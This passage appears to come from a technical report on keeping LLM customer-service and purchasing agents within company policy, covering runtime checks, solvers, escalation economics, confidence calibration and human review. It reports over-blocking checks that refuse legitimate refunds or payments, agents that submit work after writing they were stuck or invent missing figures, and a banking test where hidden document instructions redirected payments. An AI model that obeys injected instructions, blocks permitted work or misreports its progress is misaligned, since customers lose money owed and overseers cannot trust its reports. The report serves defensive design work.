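before refund(order_id, item_id, amount):
    look up the order, the item, the case and earlier refunds

    if any record, date or price is missing:
        hold for a reviewer
    if the order's owner is not the logged-in customer:
        block: "This order belongs to another account."
    if first_message_date - purchase_date > 30 days:
        block: "The customer wrote more than 30 days after purchase."
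    if the case contains no photo of this item:
        block: "Ask the customer for a photo of the damage."
    if earlier_refunds + amount > price_paid:
        block: "Refunds would exceed the price paid."
    if the customer has not agreed to this amount for this item:
        block: "Show the customer the amount and wait for her answer."
    otherwise:
        pay
```

The agent supplies only the order, the item and the amount. The check looks up everything else, finds a gap of 45 days and returns the reason for the refusal, which the agent can then explain. If the photo is missing, the agent can ask for it and try again. This also prevents near misses over the purchase date, because the check looks up the date even if the agent hasn't.

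Unless the check adds up earlier refunds, an agent could refund $25 three times for a $60 kettle. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which every step passes its own test but the total breaks the rule.

Few rules can be checked from the tool call alone. *PolicyGuide* classifies the 28 rules of tau2-bench's simulated shop by the data they need, with 14 requiring a lookup, 13 depending on the conversation and one needing both. Some conditions also require judgment. The code above can confirm that a photo exists, but not that it shows a broken kettle.

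The check has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. The airline rules in tau2-bench include two warnings that the booking system doesn't check whether a cancellation meets the rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds this check to the one function that every tool call passes through.

### Letting a model write the checks

A programmer can write one refund check by hand, but a long rulebook takes more work. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that uses language models to write the code for these checks in advance. ToolGuard first matches each passage of the rulebook to the tools it governs and invents examples of requests that obey or break the rule. It turns these examples into tests, then rewrites the code until it passes or the attempts run out. When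 the agent is running, the finished code decides whether each action can go ahead. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that lets developers add ToolGuard to their own agents.

The IBM team tested ToolGuard on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the rules forbid. The success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and pass^10 rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. These tasks can't show how often the code blocks actions that the rules permit. *PolicyGuide* reports a comparison using GPT-5.4 and ToolGuard's published code on all 50 airline tasks. Success on forbidden requests rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, but success on permitted changes fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. The paper promotes a rival method, but a drop this large is still a serious warning.

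A model can make errors when it reads the rulebook and when it writes the code. GPT-4o found about 77% of the relevant passages. When models did both steps, the resulting code passed an average of 75% of the tests that the IBM researchers had written by hand.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives two examples of such defects. A model turned the rule "authenticate the user before any action" into code that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools it needed to do so. Another generated rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. The team's software finds many of these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the data they accept. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

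A rule can have the right form and still block legitimate work, so Yu and colleagues also replay the rules over recorded conversations. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs where the agent had completed the task. A retailer can replay its own rules over past cases and inspect every correct refund they would have blocked.

With the repaired rules in place, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed data in the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent made 113 compliant changes with the check and 119 without it, so the improvement did not come from blocking nearly everything. The check took microseconds per decision. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of one rule, under which every change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the starting figure is 36.8%.

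The same system shows why some wrongly blocked actions are hard to avoid. In a banking test where documents contained hidden instructions to send money to an attacker, the check reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. Without an attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the check and 79.2% without it, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. One task was to pay a bill stored in a file. The check blocked the payment because the rule allowed payments only to accounts the customer had named or paid before, and this account number appeared only in the bill. A new supplier's first invoice would cause the same problem.

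The invented retailer can afford some wrongly blocked refunds if a person reviews them. If the check blocks all six wrong refunds a day and 2% of the 294 correct ones, that makes about 12 to review. Reviewing them costs about $40 and prevents $360 of losses. If the agent refuses all 12 without review, about six customers a day don't get money they are owed.

Writing or correcting the rules by hand is also practical. In *Soteria* (2026), preparing each rulebook took a few hours, though the researchers later found and corrected encoding errors in the rules while auditing their results. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers 43 tools with 45 human-reviewed rules, two of which are stricter than the written originals. Even a few rules can help. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), Yu and colleagues report that four handwritten checks raised GPT-4o mini's airline success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A retailer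 could start with the rules that are most expensive to break.

None of these checks catches an action the agent should have taken but didn't. If the agent never requests a refund the customer is owed, the checking code never runs. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Logical solvers

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, checked an airline agent's actions with a solver called Z3. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements all true. When the agent proposes to cancel a booking, a second model extracts facts such as the booking time from the conversation. Z3 then tests whether the rules, these facts and the statement "this cancellation is allowed" can all be true together. If they can't, the software blocks the cancellation and shows the agent which statements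 conflict. The agent can try again up to three times.

The difficulty is writing the rules in logic. One automatic translation turned the 24-hour cancellation rule into

booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed

This formula has no consequences for a ticket booked last week. The solver finds no contradiction in allowing that cancellation, so it lets the call through. A person reading the rule understands an unwritten "only", which the logic has to state. For an economy ticket, the rule should be

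cancellation allowed → booked within 24 hours, or cancelled by the airline, or covered by insurance

Simpler automatic translations contained syntax errors or left out essential conditions, and the final version needed manual correction.

Without the solver, about half of the agent's database changes were wrong. With it, 29% were wrong, but the agent also made fewer correct changes, and overall success improved only slightly. Results became more consistent, with success falling by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4 instead of 40%.

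For the retailer's refund rule, a solver adds little to ordinary code. It is more useful for a large rulebook in which rules interact, because it can also search the rules for contradictions before any customer writes. Its answer can still be wrong if it receives wrong facts, for example if the second model passes on a customer's false claim about when she booked.

### Guidance over the whole conversation

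An agent can make a mistake in a procedure before it proposes any change. To collect an overdue bill, tau2-bench's telecoms agent must check that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment, and confirm that the bill is paid before telling the customer. A check on the payment alone comes too late to prevent a mistake in the earlier steps, and it can't catch an agent that later tells the customer the bill is paid without confirming it.

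*PolicyGuide* converts the rulebook into a flowchart. Each time the customer writes, a separate model reads the conversation, finds the first step the agent has not completed and prompts the agent to do it. A tool result must confirm any facts about eligibility, but the customer's messages are enough to establish her choices.

With GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, pass^4 rose from 19.3% to 61.4% in telecoms and from 46.0% to 62.0% for the airline. In retail it rose from 59.6% to 61.4%, an increase that is not statistically significant. Telecoms probably improved more than retail because more than half of its rules prescribe an order of steps, compared with one of the 28 retail rules.

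The extra model costs between $0.34 and $0.56 per task, and it lengthened the average simulated retail conversation from 35 to 194 seconds. If the invented retailer used such a checker for all 1,000 daily cases at $0.34 each, it would pay $340 a day, almost as much as the $360 it loses to wrong refunds. Checking only the 300 refund conversations would cost $102, so the checker would have to prevent two of the six wrong refunds to pay for itself, which the weak retail result gives little reason to expect.

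The checker also doesn't fully enforce its decisions. After each customer message, the software stops the first unauthorized change but lets it through if the agent immediately tries again. In tests with customers who made false claims to get forbidden changes, 8.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 20.0% without guidance. A company that pays refunds would still want a check that blocks every unauthorized attempt.

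### Agents that check themselves

The simplest option is to ask the agent to check its own action. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) tried this on Flowr, their supermarket ordering system. Before each important action, the agent reads the applicable rules, writes down whether the action complies, and then proceeds, corrects the action or passes it to a person. One rule requires human approval for any order above $10,000.

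The team ran four scenarios ten times each with different wording. The agent made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. With so few runs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

In both errors, the agent found the right rules and recognized the problem, but then reasoned to the wrong conclusion. One error concerned a $45,000 order that the agent should have passed to a manager. A line of code comparing the order amount with the $10,000 threshold would have made the right decision every time.

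Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent that reasons about a rule's purpose can apply it to situations the rule's author did not foresee. This is plausible, but they did not compare their agent with an external check, and they recommend adding a fixed one where a company needs certainty. Other experiments made this comparison. When Zwerdling and colleagues showed an agent the rules again before each action and asked it to reconsider, pass^10 rose only from 22.7% to 27.3%, far less than with generated code. In *PolicyGuide*, pass^4 on a smaller set of retail tasks fell from 57.5% to 35.0% when the agent had the flowchart but no separate checker.

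The approaches differ mainly in how much they rely on the model they are supposed to check.

| Approach | What decides | Does it rely on the agent's own judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code | Ordinary code | No, though a model's mistakes may remain in the code |
| Solver | Logic, using facts that a second model extracts | No, but it relies on the second model |
| *PolicyGuide* | A separate copy of the agent's model | Not directly, but the copy may share its blind spots |
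| Self-checking | The agent | Yes |

### Violations the agent cannot see

Better reasoning doesn't help if the agent lacks a necessary fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to share a folder of introductory documents with a new engineer. One file has a harmless name but contains pay guidance that only managers and personnel staff may read, and nothing the agent can see reveals this.

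The researchers tested five models on 60 such cases and 60 similar but safe ones. The models broke the hidden rule in 90–98% of the risky cases. Adding the general rules to their instructions reduced the average from 95.3% to 40.7%, though the agents still couldn't see which files or people the rules applied to. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the instructions also told the agents to work fast and not ask unnecessary questions. Still, they show that agents rarely notice the missing information on their own.

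A retailer has the same problem when departments keep separate records. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has also had her bank reverse the card payment, but only the finance department's records show the reversal. Her refund passes every test in the pseudocode, and the retailer pays her twice.

This can be fixed by giving the check access to the missing records. Wu and Gong's system, Sentinel, keeps a map of people, documents and their restrictions. It makes a temporary copy of the map, applies the proposed action to the copy and tests whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. For the kettle, the software would add the $60 refund to a copy of the payment records and find that the customer would receive her money twice.

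Sentinel classified 93.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter that searched messages and files for sensitive words and figures. It still missed 37 of 304 violations, even though the researchers had given it a complete map of their invented company and designed its conditions for these kinds of cases. Real companies have missing and outdated records, so they should expect worse results. The experiment is stronger evidence that checks need company records than that a finished product would work this well.

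The agent doesn't need access to the records that the check uses. If the fraud team is investigating a customer, the check can hold her refund and send the agent only a notice that a colleague has to look at it. The agent then can't reveal the investigation to her.

### Checking what the agent tells customers

An agent's promise can cost a retailer as much as a payment, but the checks above mostly test tool calls. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude rules about what an agent may say. A retailer can check replies too by treating each one as an action, so that the agent submits a draft and the software sends it only if it passes.

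In the stricter method, ordinary code fills in important details from the records. The agent writes "Your refund of [refund amount] will go to [payment method]", and the code replaces the brackets with values from the payment system. The code rejects any draft in which the agent has typed a price or date itself. For refund terms, it inserts the approved paragraph word for word, because a small change such as "30 days from delivery" instead of "30 days from purchase" changes the promise. The agent can still choose the wrong field or the wrong customer order, so the code should also check that each value belongs to the order under discussion.

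This method makes replies stiff and covers only the details that someone planned for. Alternatively, the agent can write freely while software compares the draft with the records. If the draft promises a $79 refund by Friday, the software extracts the amount and the date, converts "Friday" into a calendar date and looks up both. It finds a refund of $60 in the records, blocks the draft and returns the correct amount.

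Numbers are fairly easy to extract, but promises are harder to find because they can be worded in many ways. A customer could reasonably read "We'll make sure you're not out of pocket" as a promise of a full refund, even though it contains no amount. Finding such statements takes a second model, which will miss some of them. *PROBE* (2026) simulates a flight-booking service and uses code to check 16 of its 20 rules, based on the agent's replies, its tool calls and the database. During training, the other four rules also needed a model's judgment, for example on whether the customer had clearly confirmed a change or whether the agent had revealed internal pricing information.

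Neither method would have stopped the retailer's false promise that the kettle would arrive on Friday, because the delivery date in the stock system was wrong. If the software had filled in the date, it would have written Friday, and if it had compared the agent's draft with the record, the two would have matched. To catch the error, the retailer has to compare the record with a separate source, such as the supplier's original email.

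## When an agent should ask a person

Some actions pass every automatic check and are still too risky to leave to an agent. A $12,000 purchase order can be within the authority limit, go to an approved supplier and follow every company rule, yet be for the wrong product. Escalation means passing such a decision to a person. It takes staff time, and the person can be wrong too, so a company has to choose which decisions are worth escalating.

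### Before the action, after it, or on a trigger

A company can require approval before every action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a checkpoint where the software pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. This is the safest pattern for actions that nobody can undo, but also the slowest. The invented retailer would need 12.5 hours of reviewers' time a day to approve its 50 purchase orders and another 25 hours to approve its 300 refunds.

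If a person reviews the agent's actions afterward, nobody has to wait, but the review may come too late to undo a mistake. If the reviewer spots a wrong order before the supplier ships it, the retailer may be able to cancel. The retailer never recovers the money from a wrong refund, though reviewing it may reveal a fault before it affects other customers.

With escalation on a trigger, the agent acts alone unless the action meets some condition. Each of the usual conditions lets certain errors through.

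| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | An order above $5,000 | Many small losses from one fault |
| Irreversible action | A contract with no right to cancel | Reversible errors that nobody notices in time |
| Low confidence | The agent reports less than 80% | Confident mistakes |
| New supplier | A company's first order | Changed terms at a familiar supplier |
| Unclear rule | Two refund conditions conflict | A clear rule that the agent misreads |
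| Customer's request | She asks for a person | Customers who don't know the agent was wrong |

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and d the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, it falls to p·(1 − d)·L, but the company also pays c for the reviewer's time and w for the delay. The review therefore saves money when

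p·d·L > c + w

Suppose the retailer's reviewers catch 70% of errors and a short delay costs nothing, so d = 0.7 and w = 0. The 70% is an assumption because d is hard to measure and can fall when reviewers see few errors.

A refund review costs $3.33, and 2% of refunds are wrong. If L is the loss from a wrong refund, the review is worth its cost when 0.02 × 0.7 × L is more than $3.33, which means a loss above $238. A purchase-order review costs $10, and 1% of orders are wrong, so the same calculation gives a threshold of $1,429. A wrong order loses 30% of its value, so the review is worth its cost for orders above about $4,760.

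The retailer's refunds are all under $100, so none is worth reviewing at the average error rate. Reviewing all 300 would cost $1,000 a day and save $252. Reviewing purchase orders could save more than it costs. If half of the 50 daily orders were for $4,000 and half for $12,000, reviewing all of them would cost $500 and save $840. Reviewing only the 25 large ones would cost $250 and save $630, leaving the retailer $40 a day better off than if it reviewed all 50.

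These thresholds depend heavily on p and d.

| | Refund loss above which review pays | Purchase-order loss | Purchase-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $238 | $1,429 | $4,760 |
| p doubles | $119 | $714 | $2,380 |
| d falls to 0.3 | $556 | $3,333 | $11,110 |
| Both | $278 | $1,667 | $5,560 |

When d falls to 0.3, the average $8,000 order is no longer worth reviewing. The order is as risky as before, but the $10 review is less effective, so the retailer should first try to improve the reviews. If waiting for approval also costs $5 per order, the starting threshold rises from $4,760 to about $7,140.

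In the formula, some triggers raise L (a large amount or an irreversible action) and others raise p (low confidence, a new supplier or an unclear rule). Separate triggers don't account for how p and L combine. Suppose 5% of orders to new suppliers are wrong. Reviewing a $4,000 order then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × $1,200 = $42, although the order is below the amount threshold. A $12,000 repeat order with a 0.2% chance of error is above the threshold, but reviewing it saves only about $5 on average. Software can multiply p by L for each order instead of testing them separately.

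Even small refunds can be worth reviewing if something has already flagged them. Reviewing a $60 refund is worthwhile when the chance of error is at least about 8%. If the retailer's pre-action check holds 12 refunds a day and half of them are wrong, each review saves $21 on average.

The formula fits less well when a customer asks for a person. Refusing her may lose the retailer a customer even if the agent was right.

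### When the reviewer is wrong

Reviewers also reject good actions. If they reject a share f of the good ones, and each wrong rejection costs G, review pays only when

p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·f·G

If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of good purchase orders, and each rejection costs $200 in lost sales and repeated work, the average cost of a review rises by about $4 and the order threshold rises from $4,760 to about $6,650. These rejections matter more when the agent makes fewer errors. If rejecting a good order cost as much as accepting a bad one, a reviewer who wrongly rejected one good order in 140 would cancel out the benefit of review.

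*Act or Escalate?* and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* reach similar rules from different assumptions. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the person is always right, so d = 1 and f = 0. If delay also costs nothing, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L, which is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should escalate only if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the loss from escalating, and L is the loss from being wrong. If the senior is right 95% of the time, a junior with a 97% chance should keep the task however large L is. The same rule would apply if the senior were a person who redoes the work instead of checking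 it. Earlier in the task, the threshold is higher because escalating also saves the junior's remaining steps.

Asking a person helps more in some cases than in others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes "learning to defer", in which a system passes a case to an expert when the expert's expected loss, plus a penalty for asking, is lower than the system's own. These are not always the cases the system is least sure about. If a photo is too blurred to show whether a kettle is broken, a reviewer can't tell either, so the agent should ask the customer for another photo. If the agent doesn't know the current warranty terms, it should look them up.

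### Where the chance of error comes from

The most direct way to estimate p in the formula is from past error rates. If staff have checked the agent's earlier answers to complaints about damaged goods and found that 10% were wrong, 10% is a sensible starting figure for the next one. But this figure doesn't account for how difficult each complaint is.

A company can also ask the agent how confident it is in each case, but the formula needs calibrated figures, meaning they match the actual success rate at every level of confidence. Researchers often report the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, called the expected calibration error.

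Calibration alone is not enough to identify an agent's mistakes. An agent that reports 98% confidence in every refund is perfectly calibrated if 2% are wrong, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

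Agreement between samples is another source. The retailer can run the agent ten times on the same email without letting it act. If nine runs produce a lead time of 41 days and one produces 14, the agreement is 90%. The software should compare the proposed actions and ignore differences in wording. Actions that look similar can still have different consequences, such as a $60 refund and a $60 store credit. This method takes ten times as much computation and misses mistakes that most runs share, which is also why voting did not steady the agents in the Beer Game.

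Finally, a company can train a separate predictor on past cases with known results. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) collects confidence signals throughout an agent's run and uses them to train a simple model that estimates the agent's chance of success. On eight benchmarks, this model was better calibrated than strong existing methods and better at separating successful runs from failed ones. In customer service, *TRACER* (2026) combines signals from the agent's and the customer's messages. On tau2-bench, its AUROC was 4.7% to 37.1% higher than that of the best existing method, depending on the model and the type of work. Predictors like these need labelled cases, and there are few of them for rare errors.

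### How well agents judge their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second copy of each model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
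| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident and were little better than chance at telling good work from bad. Kaddour and colleagues note that in 2025 Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence in every model they tested on coding tasks.

Asking the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of each check from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which recalibration can do more cheaply. If work with a stated confidence of 90% turns out right 40% of the time, software can treat 90% as 40%. Recalibrating GPT's estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, but the usual methods keep the cases in the same order, so they can't make a weak signal better at identifying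 failures.

Claude's confidence during a task was also a poor guide to when it should ask a person. It fell in 97% of tasks as the work went on, and by about as much when Claude was succeeding as when it was failing. Asking a person whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted both successful and failing tasks.

Customer service is easier than these programming tasks, and the errors may differ. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found that they were overconfident on average, mostly on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A retailer's agent with the same pattern would escalate too many routine delivery questions and too few difficult complaints. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that return unreliable evidence, such as web search, also systematically make agents overconfident.

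*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The confidence that agents stated at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and it did better overall than agreement between samples. That is much higher than the scores of 0.51 to 0.58, but the tasks and methods differed, so a retailer cannot predict from either result how its own agent will perform.

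An agent's estimate of its confidence at the final step is useful only if that step is the one that matters. If the agent pays a refund at step six and writes to the customer at step eight, doubt at step eight comes too late to stop the refund. The retailer should ask for the estimate just before the payment, when the agent has seen most of the evidence and a person can still intervene.

Training may help an agent warn of failure earlier. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent that learned to match its confidence at each step to the final result, in tests that included a simulated web shop. The AUROC of its predictions rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. From its first step, the trained agent could recognize which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A company could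 get some of the same benefit by using past error rates to identify difficult types of case and sending those to people from the start.

Multiplying the confidence of separate steps gives a poor estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's email correctly 90% of the time and places the right order 90% of the time. Multiplying gives 81%, but if the order is wrong only when the agent has misread the email, the whole task succeeds 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues prove that the product can be too high or too low even when every step is perfectly calibrated, because multiplying ignores how errors depend on each other. In their tests of four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

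### Letting the agent handle the confident cases

Even a badly calibrated confidence score can be useful if it ranks the cases the system gets wrong near the bottom. With selective prediction, the system handles cases above a chosen confidence level alone and passes the rest to a person. Lowering the level increases the share it handles alone but usually raises the error rate among those cases. Suppose the retailer's 300 daily refunds, six of them wrong, rank as follows.

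| Refunds passed to a reviewer | Handled alone | Wrong among those handled alone | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 (100%) | 6 | 2.0% |
| The 30 least confident | 270 (90%) | 3 | 1.1% |
| The 90 least confident | 210 (70%) | 1 | 0.5% |

The 30 least confident refunds include three wrong ones. Reviewing them saves 3 × 0.7 × $60 = $126 and costs $100. The next 60 include only two wrong ones, so reviewing them saves $84 and costs $200. The retailer should stop at 30, even though reviewing more would lower the error rate further. If the ranking were random, the first 30 would contain 0.6 wrong refunds on average, and reviewing them would save only $25.

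*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies this method to content moderation. A trained predictor estimates whether a model's verdict is correct. The researchers choose the threshold for human review by counting missed errors, useful reviews and needless reviews on separate test cases.

Purchase orders require much finer estimates of the chance of error. With d = 0.7, reviewing an average order is worthwhile unless that chance is below about 0.6%. An agent that reports its confidence in round numbers such as 95% can't show whether an order is above or below that threshold. To show that the orders the agent is most confident about are wrong less than 0.6% of the time, the retailer would need to check about 500 of them thoroughly and find no errors.

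### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single confidence figure with a set of possible answers. Suppose the retailer has 99 past supplier emails with known lead times. For each one, it calculates a score for how badly the true answer fitted the model's estimates. To cover 90% of cases, it sets the limit at the 90th smallest score. For a new email, the software keeps every possible lead time that scores no higher than the limit. If only "41 days" remains, the agent records it, but if "14 days" remains too, the agent asks a person. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a robot system that uses the same idea to request help when too many plans remain plausible.

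The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated. This guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if all came from the same source. New suppliers, a holiday rush or a changed email format can break this assumption. So can the agent's own actions, since each step depends on earlier ones.

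The 90% is also an average over all cases, and the errors may be concentrated in the cases the agent handles alone. If the true answer is missing from 10% of the sets and the agent acts alone on half of all cases, up to 20% of those actions could be wrong. The chance of error also adds up across steps. If each of ten steps has up to a 1% chance of error, the whole task could have up to a 10% chance. Calibrating on whole cases from different customers is probably safer than certifying each step, but the retailer still has to check whether new cases resemble the ones used for calibration.

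### Agents that choose when to ask

A company can give the agent a tool for asking questions and let it decide when to ask, instead of setting a trigger. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". A language model played the human and answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. The table shows the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

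| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of questions that were useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The GPT models asked far too rarely and filled the gaps with assumptions. Gemini found more gaps but wasted almost two questions in three. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. In 45% of the Claude failures that involved following the task's requirements, the agent submitted its work even though it had written that it was stuck.

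No task could be completed reliably without asking, so the results don't show how often these models would fail or interrupt someone in routine work. The simulated human also rejected broad questions that a helpful colleague might have answered. But the models solved most of the same tasks when they had the facts, so a lack of skill can't explain most of the drop.

Asking all the questions at the start doesn't solve this. When Claude had only the task description and no database access, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, because many gaps became visible only during the work. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding useful questions and penalizing irrelevant ones, and it improved on new tasks, including tasks of a type it had not trained on.

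DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when models choose to ask a person, separately from how well they estimate confidence. They gave eight models cases from hotel bookings, loan applications, content moderation and film ratings, and told them how accurate a prediction based on similar cases would be. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 91% for GPT-5 nano. For two models it was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even if the prediction was certain to be correct. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. A company that changes its model may therefore see escalations rise or fall sharply, even if its rules stay the same.

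Instructions partly fixed this. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5 mini made the right choice in 64.7% of cases with no cost information and little reasoning. Telling it the costs and letting it reason longer raised this to 87.1%. The same changes raised a small Qwen model's score from 62.0% to 78.8%. After the researchers trained the Qwen model to calculate the expected cost, it was right almost every time, including on a type of case it had not trained on. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, however, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary code can compare the costs, so a company should spend its effort on estimating p.

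### Several agents and one reviewer

The formula treats w as fixed, but the delay depends on how many other questions are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that send their questions to the same person. In its running example, each agent handles a purchase for a manager and lacks a detail, such as the longest acceptable lead time. The agent can search earlier orders, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't need the answer, such as comparing prices.

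Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a missing detail is somewhere in the old orders, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails, the third has 14%. At some point, asking a person becomes better than searching again.

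An agent with plenty of other work can benefit from asking earlier, because the manager can answer while the agent works. The agent can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it. Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that ranks each agent's question separately is always best, because answering one agent delays the others.

The paper's own method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules. It also had the lowest mean cost in every setting tested with real language-model agents. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the company knows how likely each search is to succeed, so a real company should expect to save less.

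The retailer can use a simpler version. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can check the 25 large orders, which take 6.25 hours, and then 21 refunds at five minutes each. If more cases arrive, each review also means dropping another and losing what it would have saved. She should therefore start with the cases that save the most per minute, adjusted for how much a delay would cost.

### Changing the threshold

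Wang and colleagues cite OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, which can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation rules when staff are short. Escalating fewer cases at such times can make sense, because a reviewer's time is worth more when it is scarce. But staff are often busiest during a holiday rush, when unusual cases may also make the agent less reliable.

A threshold can also depend on the agent's record. Published tests of this are hard to find, but under the formula, if the error rate for purchase orders falls from 1% to 0.5%, the order threshold doubles to about $9,520, and reviewers can spend their time elsewhere. It is hard to know that the rate has fallen, though, even if reviewers check 100 orders and find nothing wrong.

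| True error rate | Share of errors the reviewers catch | Chance that they find none in 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 50% |
| 2% | 70% | 24% |
| 2% | 30% | 55% |

The worse agent with the weaker reviewers is the most likely to have a clean record. A period without reported errors may therefore mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped looking closely, or it may not be evidence of either. If the retailer responds by raising the threshold, nobody checks the orders below it, so the retailer stops collecting evidence on those orders and their record stays clean.

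The retailer should therefore require a fixed amount of evidence before it raises the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, reviewers who catch 70% of errors would have to check about 850 orders, or 17 days of the retailer's orders, without finding an error. The retailer could test whether reviewers are still catching errors by adding a few deliberately wrong orders, which the software removes before anyone sends them. After raising the threshold, it should keep reviewing a random sample of the smaller orders. It should also return to the old threshold whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools, and treat each new supplier separately. Otherwise, a supplier could build a good record with small, honest orders before sending a false invoice.

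Tightening can be faster, but the retailer expects a wrong order every two days, so reacting to every error would keep the threshold permanently low. If reviewers check all 50 orders a day and catch 70% of errors, they find an average of 1.75 in a five-day week. They would find five or more by chance in about 3% of weeks, so five is a reasonable alarm level. But if the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only about 27% of weeks. The retailer should also lower the threshold immediately after a single very expensive error.

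## What human reviewers catch and miss

The escalation formula assumed that reviewers catch 70% of wrong actions. In recent experiments, people reviewing AI work caught a smaller share, and in the largest test of agent actions they caught about one in seven. Reviewing costs the same whether or not reviewers catch the errors, so a company needs to know which errors its own reviewers catch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they approve them by reflex. Sending fewer cases helps a fatigued reviewer, who may not read them at all, but not a reviewer with automation bias, who may read the whole case and still believe the agent.

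Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

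### Dangerous commands among routine ones

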